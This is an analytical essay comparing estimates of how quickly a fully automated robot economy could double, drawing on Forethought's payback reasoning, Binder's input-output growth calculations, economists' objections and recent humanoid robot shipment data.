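Forethought's other estimate comes from a thought experiment in which humanoid robots fall from the sky. The robots can do any physical task a person can, cost as much to make as today's humanoids, and work under AI direction. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot can do three times as much work by running day and night, and Forethought assumes that good direction doubles that, so each robot does $240,000 of work a year. A robot that costs $100,000 therefore pays for itself in five months. Forethought puts the cost of current humanoids at $30,000 to $150,000, so the payback time ranges from about six weeks to seven and a half months.

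Forethought considers this too fast, partly because the price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory. A manufacturer might spread the cost of its plant over ten years of output. If the number of robots doubled every year, each year's growth would need its own new factories, and the charge would be ten times as high. Suppose that a share c of today's $100,000 pays for plant. The doubling time T, in years, then satisfies this equation, in thousands of dollars:

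240 × T = 100 × (1 − c) + 100 × c × (10 / T)

The left side is what a robot earns in one doubling time, and the right side is the cost of a new robot plus its share of a new factory.

| Share of the robot's price that pays for plant | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5 months |
| 10% | 10 months |
| 20% | 13 months |
| 50% | 19 months |
| 100% | 24 months |

Forethought doesn't solve an equation like this, but it judges that a doubling time of two years would be long enough to account for the extra cost. That seems cautious, since the equation would give two years only if plant made up the whole price. But plant's share of the price should include the plants of every supplier back to the mine, so it is higher than the robot maker's own accounts would show.

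Building quickly also costs more. A factory usually takes one or two years to build, and Forethought thinks a five-month doubling time would require building one in weeks, a fiftyfold speed-up. This probably overstates the speed-up needed, because builders could spend several months on each factory if they started enough of them early. They would still have to work several times faster than usual.

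These two corrections bring Forethought's estimate to between one and two years. Forethought then lowers it to about a year or less, because AI replacing human thinking might halve the cost of a robot. It considers this method less reliable than the one based on capital. Its conclusions also differ slightly between the main text, which gives an expected doubling time on the order of a year, and the appendix, which ends with "a few years" just after listing reasons to expect the shorter end of the range.

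### Financial returns and physical copying

The researcher Carl Shulman made a similar argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. He said that the car industry makes more than 60 million cars a year, and that the same mass of machinery would be enough for a billion human-sized robots. If a $50,000 robot did a few hundred thousand dollars of factory work a year, it would pay for itself within months.

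The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that this was a financial return, and Shulman agreed that financial and physical returns would differ. In Shulman's own example, a computer chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars and does work that would otherwise cost $100 an hour earns back its price in a few weeks. No chip factory can build another chip factory that quickly. The buyer recovers the money so fast because the chip replaces a highly paid person.

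The payback time of a robot depends on local wages. Shulman puts the average income worldwide at around $10,000 a year. At that wage, Forethought's robot would do $60,000 of work a year and take 20 months to pay for itself instead of five, even though building it would take the same materials and machine time. Wages would also fall if robots became as common as workers, so the payback time could change even if factories kept making robots at the same rate.

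A single buyer can ignore all this because existing factories will sell one more robot at the usual price. But if every owner ordered another robot after five months, the factories, their suppliers and their power stations would also have to double in five months. Private payback times are a good reason to expect heavy investment in robots, but they don't show that industry could fill the orders.

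To estimate the physical return, Shulman counts the cost of machines and materials but not labour. He thinks mass production and AI engineering could cut the cost of a $50,000 robot to $5,000. Building a factory for one year's output instead of ten could then multiply the capital cost per robot by ten. The two effects roughly cancel, and he concludes that the number of robots would double in less than a year, and later in months.

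Forethought makes the same correction for new factories. The main difference is that Shulman assumes a tenfold saving, while Forethought assumes a twofold one. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 today, all of it plant, and does $300,000 of work a year. The equation above gives a doubling time of about five months with Shulman's saving and eleven months with Forethought's. Shulman gives sensible reasons to expect costs to fall, but neither he nor Forethought derives the size of the saving from engineering data.

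### Experience curves and acceleration

Robots would probably become easier to make as factories made more of them. An experience curve describes how unit cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative production doubles. Forethought reasons that if robots become twice as easy to make, a given number of robots can build twice as many new ones in a year, so the growth rate doubles. It found no trustworthy experience curve for robots, so it used those of other industries.

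| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |

Forethought used these figures to estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. The estimate leaves out the slowest chemical and energy technologies, although a robot economy would need both industries. Unlike the other figures, those for agriculture, chips and the whole economy count cumulative research spending, not units produced. Applying them to robots assumes that research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does.

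Even modest learning makes growth accelerate sharply. Suppose 100,000 robots start with a doubling time of one year, and their cost halves with every three doublings of their number. The growth rate is then proportional to the cube root of the number of robots.

| Number of robots | Time since the start | Doubling time at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | 1 year |
| 800,000 | 2.2 years | 6 months |
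| 100 million | 3.9 years | 5 weeks |
| 100 billion | 4.3 years | 4 days |
| 100 trillion | 4.3 years | 9 hours |

The last thousandfold increase takes about two weeks. If the formula held indefinitely, the number of robots would become infinite shortly afterwards, so something outside the formula has to stop the growth.

### An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude

Forethought expects energy to limit the number of robots. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth. If each robot needed 100 watts, as a human body does, 5% of that sunlight would power 100 trillion robots. That is a billion times the number of humanoids that companies had made by May 2025, which Forethought puts at under 100,000.

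Forethought then assumes that the doubling time falls by one order of magnitude for every five, three or one orders of magnitude of growth in production. Starting from one year, this gives doubling times of about six days, nine hours or 0.03 seconds, respectively. Light takes longer than 0.03 seconds to cross the Earth, so the last curve clearly cannot continue that far. At the slow end of Forethought's table, where halving the cost takes ten doublings, the doubling time is about six and a half weeks. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and William MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling times, which are near the slower end of Forethought's range.

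Experience curves can continue through many doublings of production. The cost of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth with each doubling, over more than 20 doublings since the 1970s. But that took about half a century, and other industries supplied the glass, metal and electricity. It is hard to know how much of the fall came from making more panels and how much came from research elsewhere. AI could also speed up that research, but we can't tell from the solar record by how much.

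The billionfold increase applies only to humanoids, which companies have barely begun to make. Forethought acknowledges that other kinds of capital could improve more slowly and hold back growth. The world has already made around 70 billion tonnes of steel, for example. Building 100 trillion robots that each weighed 60 kilograms and were half steel by weight would take 3 trillion tonnes, about 43 times as much. If costs halved with every three doublings of cumulative production, steel would become only about 3.5 times cheaper, while humanoids would become a thousand times cheaper. If steelmaking accounted for just a tenth of the original work, the doubling time would be about eleven days instead of nine hours, and steelmaking would take up nearly all of that time.

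The energy needed to build robots limits how fast their number can double. Making a kilogram of steel from ore takes roughly 20 megajoules, and aluminium takes several times more. At an average of 50 megajoules per kilogram, a 60-kilogram robot would take 3 gigajoules to build, about as much as it would use in a year at 100 watts. The final doubling, from 50 trillion robots to 100 trillion, would therefore take nearly six months even if the entire energy budget went into construction. Lighter robots or materials that take less energy to make would shorten this, but a nine-hour doubling would require cutting the energy per robot by a factor of more than 400.

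The extrapolation also treats a fall in cost as an equal fall in production time. Cost can fall because a manufacturer finds a cheaper material or accepts a smaller profit, neither of which makes a factory faster. A cheap process can also be slow. Ordinary concrete, for example, costs little but takes about four weeks to reach its rated strength.

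## Growth rates calculated from national input-output tables

National input-output tables record how much each industry buys from every other industry, so they include the suppliers that payback calculations leave out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly American industry could remobilise.

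Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applied the tables to a robot economy in a series of essays, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He calculated the von Neumann growth rate of an economy that reinvests all its output, uses AI and robots for every job, and otherwise keeps today's technology. From this, he estimated that such an economy would double about once a year.

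### The balance equation

The Census Bureau surveys American businesses every five years, and the latest detailed tables cover 2017. Binder uses 398 industries, each with its own product, and builds three matrices, or grids of numbers:

- A, for inputs, lists the dollars of each product that an industry uses up to make a dollar of output, such as the electricity in a dollar of aluminium.
- B, for capital, lists the dollars of each kind of building and equipment that an industry must own for each dollar of yearly output.
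- D, for depreciation, lists the dollars of buildings and equipment that wear out each year for each dollar of yearly output. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year, and structures lose 2–4%.

He also counts the roads, water systems and public power plants that industries rely on as part of their capital, which raises the total from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. If people consume nothing and there is no foreign trade, industry uses up part of the output as inputs, replaces worn-out capital with another part, and adds the rest to its capital. An economy growing at a rate g has to add g times the capital it already has, so:

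x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The von Neumann growth rate is the value of g that satisfies this equation with no industry producing a negative amount, and x gives the mix of industries that achieves it. A computer finds both by calculating the largest eigenvalue of the matrix (I − A − D)⁻¹B, where I is the identity matrix. When multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix scales them all by the same factor, that factor is an eigenvalue of the matrix. The growth rate g is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue.

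In the made-up economy of steel and machines, each new machine takes 1.5 machine-years of work, so the equation reduces to 1 = 1.5g, which again gives g = 0.667. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the equation becomes 1 = 1.5 × (g + 0.1). The growth rate falls to 0.567, and the doubling time rises from 12.5 months to just under 15.

Although the tables are in dollars, the general level of prices doesn't affect the result. If steel cost twice as much, both the steel in every product and the output of the steel industry would double in dollars, so g would stay the same. The method therefore avoids many of the problems of measuring a robot economy by GDP, provided that all buyers pay about the same price for the same thing.

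With free labour and factories running as they do now, the 398 industries could grow at a rate of 0.61 a year and double in 1.1 years. That is faster than the payback time of American manufacturing implies, even though the 398 industries include mines and power stations. The estimate is higher because Binder counts only buildings and equipment as capital, not research, and because he lets the mix of industries shift to the one that grows fastest.

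| Industry | Share of output today | Share at the fastest growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The fastest-growing economy makes almost nothing for consumers and does a lot of construction. Construction needs little capital today because people do most of the work, so the growth rate depends on how much it costs to replace them with robots.

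### Robots and computers in place of workers

Binder adds two industries to the tables, one making robots and one running data centres. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000 in mass production and works around the clock, replacing about four workers who each earn $70,000 a year. An industry therefore has to own about ten cents' worth of robots for each dollar of yearly wages for physical work.

The robots' AI runs in data centres, which also replace office workers. Binder uses an estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that 10¹⁵ calculations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips can do 30 times as many. It can also run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works about 2,000, so one server replaces about 130 workers. The server costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, which is about five cents for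 every dollar those workers earn in a year. Binder says that it pays for itself in about a week, but these figures imply about two and a half weeks.

Including the cost of robots and computing at these prices barely slows growth. With factories running around the clock, it lowers the rate from 0.85 to 0.79. If both cost ten times as much, the rate falls to 0.46, and the doubling time rises from 10.5 months to 18. In his later essay, Binder writes that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, which doesn't fit his own figures.

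The computing estimate is especially uncertain because Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. In a comment on the series, Binder, posting as djbinder, acknowledged that growth could be much slower if computing cost a thousand times more. He expects the slowdown would be short, since the cost of running AI keeps falling.

### The results step by step

The growth rate also depends on how many hours a week factories run. Binder uses the Census Bureau's estimate of what plants could produce in an emergency, working around the clock with normal stops for maintenance. He then calculates a theoretical maximum in which every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. He expects a robot economy to fall between the two, since robots would do maintenance faster than people, but tools would still wear out and equipment would need to cool.

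| Growth rate per year after each step | Plants run as today | Emergency running | All 168 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing replace labour | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New capital takes time to build | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

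If people consume none of the output, the economy doubles in 1.2 years with emergency running and in about nine months with plants running all week. If they consume part of it, the doubling times rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years.

Much of the gain from longer hours comes from industries that now work ordinary shifts. Construction crews work about 40 hours a week and mines about 46, so running day and night all week would more than triple the output of the same equipment. This seems more plausible for an excavator than for a whole building site, where crews often have to wait for one another.

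The mining step allows for poorer ore. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would mean mining about as much copper as has been mined so far. Binder estimates that the ore would then contain about 0.37% copper, compared with 0.5% today, and 0.15% once the economy was ten times its present size. Halving the copper content doubles the rock a mine has to process for each tonne of copper, so at 0.15% each tonne would need about 3.3 times as much mining capital as today. This has little effect on growth because mining is a small part of the economy, iron ore is plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. For minerals other than fuels, Binder puts the effect on the growth rate at about 0.02 a year.

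Oil and gas matter more, because people have already used about half the recoverable oil, and Binder calculates that the rest couldn't support an economy five times today's size. He also uses the doubled capital needs of mining and fossil fuels as a rough allowance for switching to renewable power. When he models the switch in detail, the growth rate before construction lags falls much further, to 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage at projected 2030 costs, or 0.50 with nuclear power. Both are well below the 0.70 in the table, so the final rate of 0.59 is probably too high for an economy that gives up fossil fuels, unless its energy technology improves. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* covers such improvements.

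### Construction lags

To see how much a construction lag slows growth, suppose that each dollar of capital produces r dollars of new capital a year, which starts work L years later. The capital that starts work today then comes from output L years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). The growth rate is therefore:

g = r × e^(−gL)

The growth rate appears on both sides because the same delay reduces growth more in a faster-growing economy. For r = 0.8, g is 0.68 with a three-month lag and 0.38 with a two-year lag. The two-year lag raises the doubling time to 22 months, from about ten months without a lag.

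| Growth rate without a lag | With a 3-month lag | With a 1-year lag | With a 2-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| 1.6 | 1.19 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 3.2 | 1.96 | 1.08 | 0.74 |

Long lags reduce the benefit of better machines. If machines could copy themselves four times as fast, the growth rate would nearly triple with a three-month lag but not quite double with a two-year lag. Anyone who forecasts that a robot economy will double every few weeks therefore has to explain how robots could build factories in weeks.

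Binder's full model gives buildings and equipment separate lags. The results above use six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Buildings make up about half of capital. If they took effect two years late and equipment took effect at once, the rate with emergency running would fall from 0.79 to 0.49.

The effective lag is only about half the construction time, because builders use materials gradually and the last ones go in just before the factory opens. A six-month lag therefore corresponds to about a year of construction. Most factories take one or two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robots working day and night could finish most factories in three to six months. His six-month assumption is therefore cautious if ordinary factories set the pace of growth, but some power stations and chip factories take much longer to build.

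### How much people would consume

Binder calculates how much people would consume with a standard economic model by Frank Ramsey, in which a planner chooses between spending now and growing faster. The resulting growth rate is:

g = (r − ρ) / η

Here r is the growth rate with everything reinvested, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 1.5, it is worth about a third as much. Surveys of economists and studies of behaviour mostly put η between 1 and 2.

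Binder calculated the doubling times of 2.2 and 1.2 years using η = 1.5 and a discount rate of 10% a year. Economists usually discount future welfare by about 1% a year, but 10% could make sense if people thought a war or an AI disaster might soon destroy whatever they built. At a rate of 1%, the doubling time with emergency running would be about 1.8 years instead of 2.2.

Binder thinks competition could lead to more saving than this. Suppose two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting all their output. If one did so and the other reinvested only half, the first would produce more than twice as much as the second after two years. Military rivals could well accept lower consumption for a while to avoid falling behind. But China has reinvested more of its output than almost any other large economy, and its share peaked at a little under half. Reinvesting everything is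 therefore better treated as an upper limit than as a forecast.

### Eighteen countries

Binder also repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using tables with 45 industries. Two results were outliers. Ireland's growth rate is too high because multinational companies report profits there that they earn elsewhere, and Britain's capital data appear to be faulty. The other 16 growth rates ranged from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France and averaged 0.54, which corresponds to a doubling time of 1.3 years.

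The rate for the United States was also estimated at 0.54, compared with 0.61 from its own more detailed tables. Broad categories lower the estimate because they mix products that a growing economy needs with others that it doesn't. The other countries' rates would therefore probably be a little higher with more detailed data.

The agreement among the 18 countries makes it unlikely that something peculiar to American statistics produced the result. It is less useful for testing the method, because any flaw in the assumptions would affect every country. The sample also excludes China, which has by far the largest manufacturing industry. Binder couldn't find reliable Chinese data, but he expects China's growth rate to be somewhat faster because its industry uses more labour and less capital.

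### Moving from today's mix of industries

The United States couldn't grow at these rates straight away, because it has too many shops, offices and consumer industries and too few machine makers and metalworks. The second part of the series covers how long it would take to change this mix.

A simple version starts with an automated sector that reinvests all its output and also receives a fixed share f of national income each year. If r is its growth rate and k is the capital needed per dollar of yearly output, the sector matches today's whole economy after:

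t = (1/r) × ln(1 + rk/f)

Investing 13% of national income in the self-replicating robot sector, about the share Americans now spend on buildings and equipment, would double total output in about five years. Cutting the investment to 0.1% would lengthen the doubling time only to about 12 years, because most of the sector's growth comes from its own output.

In the full model, a planner decides each year how to expand 71 industries while keeping people's consumption at today's level. Binder uses electricity to measure the size of the economy, since everything needs it. Machinery and metals can double within months because they start small, but utilities grow more slowly because they are already large and need a lot of capital.

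| Conditions | Electricity doubles | Quadruples | Reaches eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants run as today, no lags | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Emergency running, no lags | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |
| Emergency running, half-year lag, up to half of output reinvested | 4.3 years | 6.6 years | – |

Reinvesting more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up growth, because the machine makers can't use the extra money any faster. Even with 30% reinvested and a one-year lag, electricity doubles in under seven years. In the model, there are hundreds of millions of robots by year eight if plants run around the clock.

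Converting existing buildings and machines to new uses saves a few months at most. People still need most factories, while houses and shops contain little that would help make machinery. The rapid conversion of car plants in *AI 2027* could still happen, but this suggests that robot output would then grow much faster than the energy supply and the rest of the economy.

These times are counted from when AI and robots can already do every job, and they assume a planner who knows years ahead what each industry will need. Real investors would build too much of some things and too little of others, and the first automated factories would probably take longer to build than later ones. On the other hand, companies may build many of the necessary factories before automation is complete.

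### Leaving out what only people need

Binder argues that a robot economy would soon change its production methods, because American factories are suited to human workers earning human wages. In the third part of the series, he estimates how much faster the economy could then grow with only technology that exists or has existed. His central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

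The starting point is a rate of 0.68, calculated with emergency running and more detailed lags for each industry. It assumes no waiting for permits and construction as fast as the best examples today, and it leaves out the costs of poorer ore and scarcer oil.

Binder then removes everything that industries buy only because they employ people. A mining company would no longer need to provide lunches, run a payroll department or rent offices for its managers. Vehicles would cost a little less without cabs. These changes raise the growth rate to 0.88, and the biggest saving comes from offices. He is most confident about this step, and it seems safer than the others because it mostly involves leaving things out.

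Binder expects a smaller gain from better management. In a typical manufacturing industry, plants near the top produce about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. He attributes about a third of this gap to things AI could plausibly fix, such as poor management and outdated software.

### Cheaper capital that wears out sooner

A fast-growing economy should also build less durable things. Suppose a company can buy a machine for $100 that lasts 30 years or one for $70 that lasts ten, and both do the same work. At 5% interest, the durable machine costs about $6.40 a year over its life and the cheaper one about $8.90. At 70% interest, closer to what capital would earn in a robot economy, they cost about $70 and $49 a year. The cheaper machine is now the better buy because almost all of the cost is interest, and replacing it sooner adds little. An economy that doubles every year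 will be about a billion times larger after 30 years, so the last years of a durable machine's life hardly matter.

It is unclear how far engineers could take this, because a foundation still has to hold up its building and a power line still has to carry its current. Anthropic's AI model Claude supplied the limits for each kind of capital, and no measurements support them. With those limits, this change alone would raise the growth rate from 0.68 to almost 0.85. Binder is unsure that engineers could achieve this, and uses a smaller reduction in capital for his central case.

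### Why the methods of 1947 grow faster

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with older American tables and found that the 1947 economy had a von Neumann growth rate more than twice that of the 2017 economy. Since 1947, companies have made progress mostly by replacing workers with machinery. Each worker produces far more, but each dollar of output also needs more capital. This made sense when workers were expensive, but a robot economy has cheap workers and needs to save capital instead.

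In a made-up example, two steel mills have the same output. The old one has 50 workers and $20 million of machinery, and the new one has five workers and $50 million of machinery. With wages of $70,000 and interest at 5%, labour and interest cost $4.5 million a year at the old mill and $2.85 million at the new one, so companies build the new one. At Binder's prices, the robots and computing to replace one worker cost about $11,000. With robots replacing all the workers, the old mill needs about $20.6 million of capital in total and the new one just over $50 million, so a robot economy could build more than two mills of the old type for the price of one new one.

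Binder combines production methods from different years rather than assuming that the whole economy would go back to 1947. He finds 97 products, such as electricity and aluminium, that are similar enough to compare across tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, and uses a computer to choose the best method for each. Each method must still use construction and business services from its own year, and all robots and computing come from 2017. The chosen methods are mostly the oldest ones for heavy industry and those of 1987 for machinery.

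| Methods, with emergency running and short lags | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 2017 methods without what serves human workers | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| The same, with better management, shorter-lived capital and more labour in place of machinery | 1.28–1.41 | About 6 months |
| Best methods for the most comparable products, without what serves human workers | 1.12 | 7.5 months |
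| Best methods for all 97 products, with better management and shorter-lived capital as well | 1.69–1.84 | Under 5 months |

The rate of 1.12 is better supported because it comes from comparing physical amounts of products, such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours. For many of the other products, Binder had to compare inflation-adjusted sales, which can miss improvements in quality.

The capital figures for 1947 may also be too low for a robot economy, which would have to build everything new. Private companies had invested little during fifteen years of depression and war, so much of their plant was old, and national accounts give old plant a low value. The size of the result is therefore unconvincing, but its direction is convincing because mechanisation has clearly replaced labour with capital since 1947.

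These rates all leave out consumption. Under the same saving assumptions as before, rates of 1 and 2 a year would give doubling times of about 14 and 6.5 months.

### Averages and fixed recipes

Even a table with 398 industries combines very different products, so it can hide a single product that is hard to expand. The capital data are coarser, with only about 70 industry groups. The calculation therefore uses the electronics industry's average capital per dollar of output for chip factories, although they are among the most expensive buildings in the world. Readers of the series suggested that chips could be a bottleneck. Binder, again as djbinder, replied that chips are a small share of the capital needed, but said he hadn't looked in detail and might have missed a problem inside a larger industry.

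Imports cause a similar difficulty. Binder's economy has no foreign trade, so it has to make everything the United States now buys abroad, and he assumes it would use American methods. For products that no American company makes, the tables contain only the methods for making roughly similar products.

The tables may also be a poor guide to fast growth because they describe mature factories in an economy growing at 2 or 3% a year. At a growth rate of 0.59, about 45% of all capital would be less than a year old, even before counting replacements. New factories often run badly at first while engineers fix their problems. Binder's third part partly accounts for this by including start-up delays for 19 industries, such as metals, chemicals and chips. In the recipes, doubling every input also doubles the output, which may stop being true as good sites and cooling water become scarce.

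Binder replies that technology would not stay fixed for long, because within a few doublings AI minds would far outnumber human ones. That is a good reason to expect better methods eventually, but a weaker reason to expect the first few doublings to go as smoothly as the tables imply.

### Who would buy the output

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), the economist Samuel Hammond argues that production must ultimately serve consumption. If owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, factories would produce more than anyone wanted, profits would collapse and the investment would be wasted, as it was in China's empty cities.

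Binder answers that bringing everyone in the world up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But a tenfold increase is only 3.3 doublings, so an economy that doubled every year could achieve it within four years of reaching full speed. After that, the owners would need another reason to keep building, such as new products or an arms race. Binder thinks competition between countries would provide one. A lack of demand therefore seems unlikely to stop the first few doublings, but it could easily slow the later ones.

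### Hammond's case against explosive growth

Hammond (2023) traces earlier forecasts that world GDP will grow by 30% a year, doubling every two to three years, to a model in which output is proportional to K^α, where K is capital. The growth rate stays constant if α is exactly 1, but if α is even slightly lower, each extra machine adds less output than the one before and growth eventually slows.

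Hammond is right about the very long run, but if α were only slightly below 1, growth would slow too gradually to prevent an industrial explosion. If α were 0.9, for example, the growth rate would be proportional to K^(−0.1). An economy that started by doubling every year would still double every two years after its capital had grown a thousandfold.

He compares AI workers to the migrant workers of Qatar, whose labour is cheap because there are so many of them. The comparison fits an economy that adds workers without adding machines, but Binder's economy would add both in proportion. It couldn't add land, sunlight or ore, so α would probably stay close to 1 until those ran short.

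Hammond also cites evidence that research is getting harder. American research productivity halves every 13 years, so scientists must keep increasing their effort to improve technology at the same rate. This weakens forecasts that rely on AI making rapid discoveries, but it has little effect on Binder's calculation, which requires no discoveries once AI can do every job. Hammond expects AI to cause a large but temporary acceleration and doubts that growth will ever stay at 30% a year.

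### Weak links

The most developed economic argument for slow growth comes from the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they treat the economy as a chain of tasks, all of them essential. Having far more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. They measure this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which they set at 0.3. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of costs, while nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of:

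(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti estimate that work people could do remotely on a computer accounts for about a third of GDP. Doing all of it infinitely well would raise output by less than a fifth. If tasks making up 95% of costs could be done in unlimited amounts, output would rise only 3.6-fold.

They then simulate the future, letting automation speed up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If machines improve at the pace typical of American business since 1950, growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy improves like the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that scenario, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), growth in the fastest scenario of a later version reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian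 Investor expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner.

The historical data behind these simulations are weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks industries had automated in each decade, and they call this measurement "heroic". They estimate that in American business, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

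Binder replies that people can move to the tasks that machines can't do. If one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow 20-fold before running out of workers. This reply is compatible with the weak-links formula, which assumes the number of people on each remaining task stays the same. If 20 times as many people did the last 5% of tasks, output could rise another 20-fold, to about 72 times its starting level, or just over six doublings. Retraining would take time, and many people might be unable or unwilling to do the remaining jobs, so the real limit would be lower.

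Which tasks remain unautomated also matters. As examples, Jones and Tonetti suggest caring for a confused patient at night, teaching kindergarten, playing professional sport, negotiating a delicate business deal and rewiring an old building. Few of these are necessary for making steel or robots. If machines could do everything in the industrial supply chain, factories could keep doubling while GDP grew slowly, because people would spend most of their money on services that remained expensive. A single unautomated task in mining or machine repair would be a much more serious obstacle to that doubling.

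Economists agree more with Binder about full automation than their forecasts suggest. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate even if people still did the research. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines can do every task. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones writes that faster growth requires machines that can do the vast majority of tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes the bottlenecks created by tasks machines can't do.

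### Possible or likely

Governments could also choose to slow the growth of a robot economy. Binder expects regulation to delay an industrial explosion but not to stop it, because a country that allowed robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. He thinks the time companies need to adopt the technology would delay it by only a few years. His tables provide no evidence for these judgements about politics and business.

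Vasco Grilo (2026), introducing the podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, wrote that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This is a fair criticism, because the tables can't show when machines will be able to do every job in the supply chain, or whether their owners will choose to reinvest the output. Binder himself says that forecasting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen, and that such forecasts may be right.

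## How fast robot production has grown in practice

Binder's growth rates describe an economy that nobody has run. Production records show how quickly real factories, with human workers and managers, have increased their output of robots, and of planes and tanks in wartime. Epoch AI collected both kinds of record in April 2026. These are its estimates for robots:

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
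|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Robotic arms are the oldest of these products, and car and electronics factories buy most of them. According to The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived*, yearly installations of industrial robots surged during the pandemic and then levelled off, with 542,000 installed in 2024. But a mature market can speed up again, as this one did in the 2010s, when Chinese manufacturers began buying large numbers of arms after sales had long been flat.

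Epoch AI trusts the quadruped trend more than the humanoid one because companies use quadrupeds for inspection and security work. Chinese makers have also undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by over 90%, and the cheapest models cost about $1,600.

### A trend from a small base

If humanoid output doubled every six months, it would rise from 16,000 in 2025 to 65 million in 2031 and a billion in 2033. Epoch AI doubts that the trend will last. A company that makes a few hundred robots a year can double its output by renting another hall and hiring more staff, but one that makes 500,000 needs new factories and suppliers. Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, also account for most of the trend. Fortune (2026) reported that each shipped over 5,000 of the roughly 13,000 humanoids that the research firm Omdia counted for 2025.

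So far the trend has nearly held. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted over 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. It counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. Counterpoint's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same figure for 2025 as Epoch AI, so a total of 54,000 would mean a doubling time of a little under seven months.

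Other counts for the first half of 2026 differ widely. *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (TechNode, 2026) gives 19,100. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a figure of nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report that put shipments from China alone at more than 40,000. Analysts may disagree about which machines count as humanoids. The growth rates vary less than the totals. Counterpoint's, TechNode's and IDC's figures all imply doubling times between five and just over six months.

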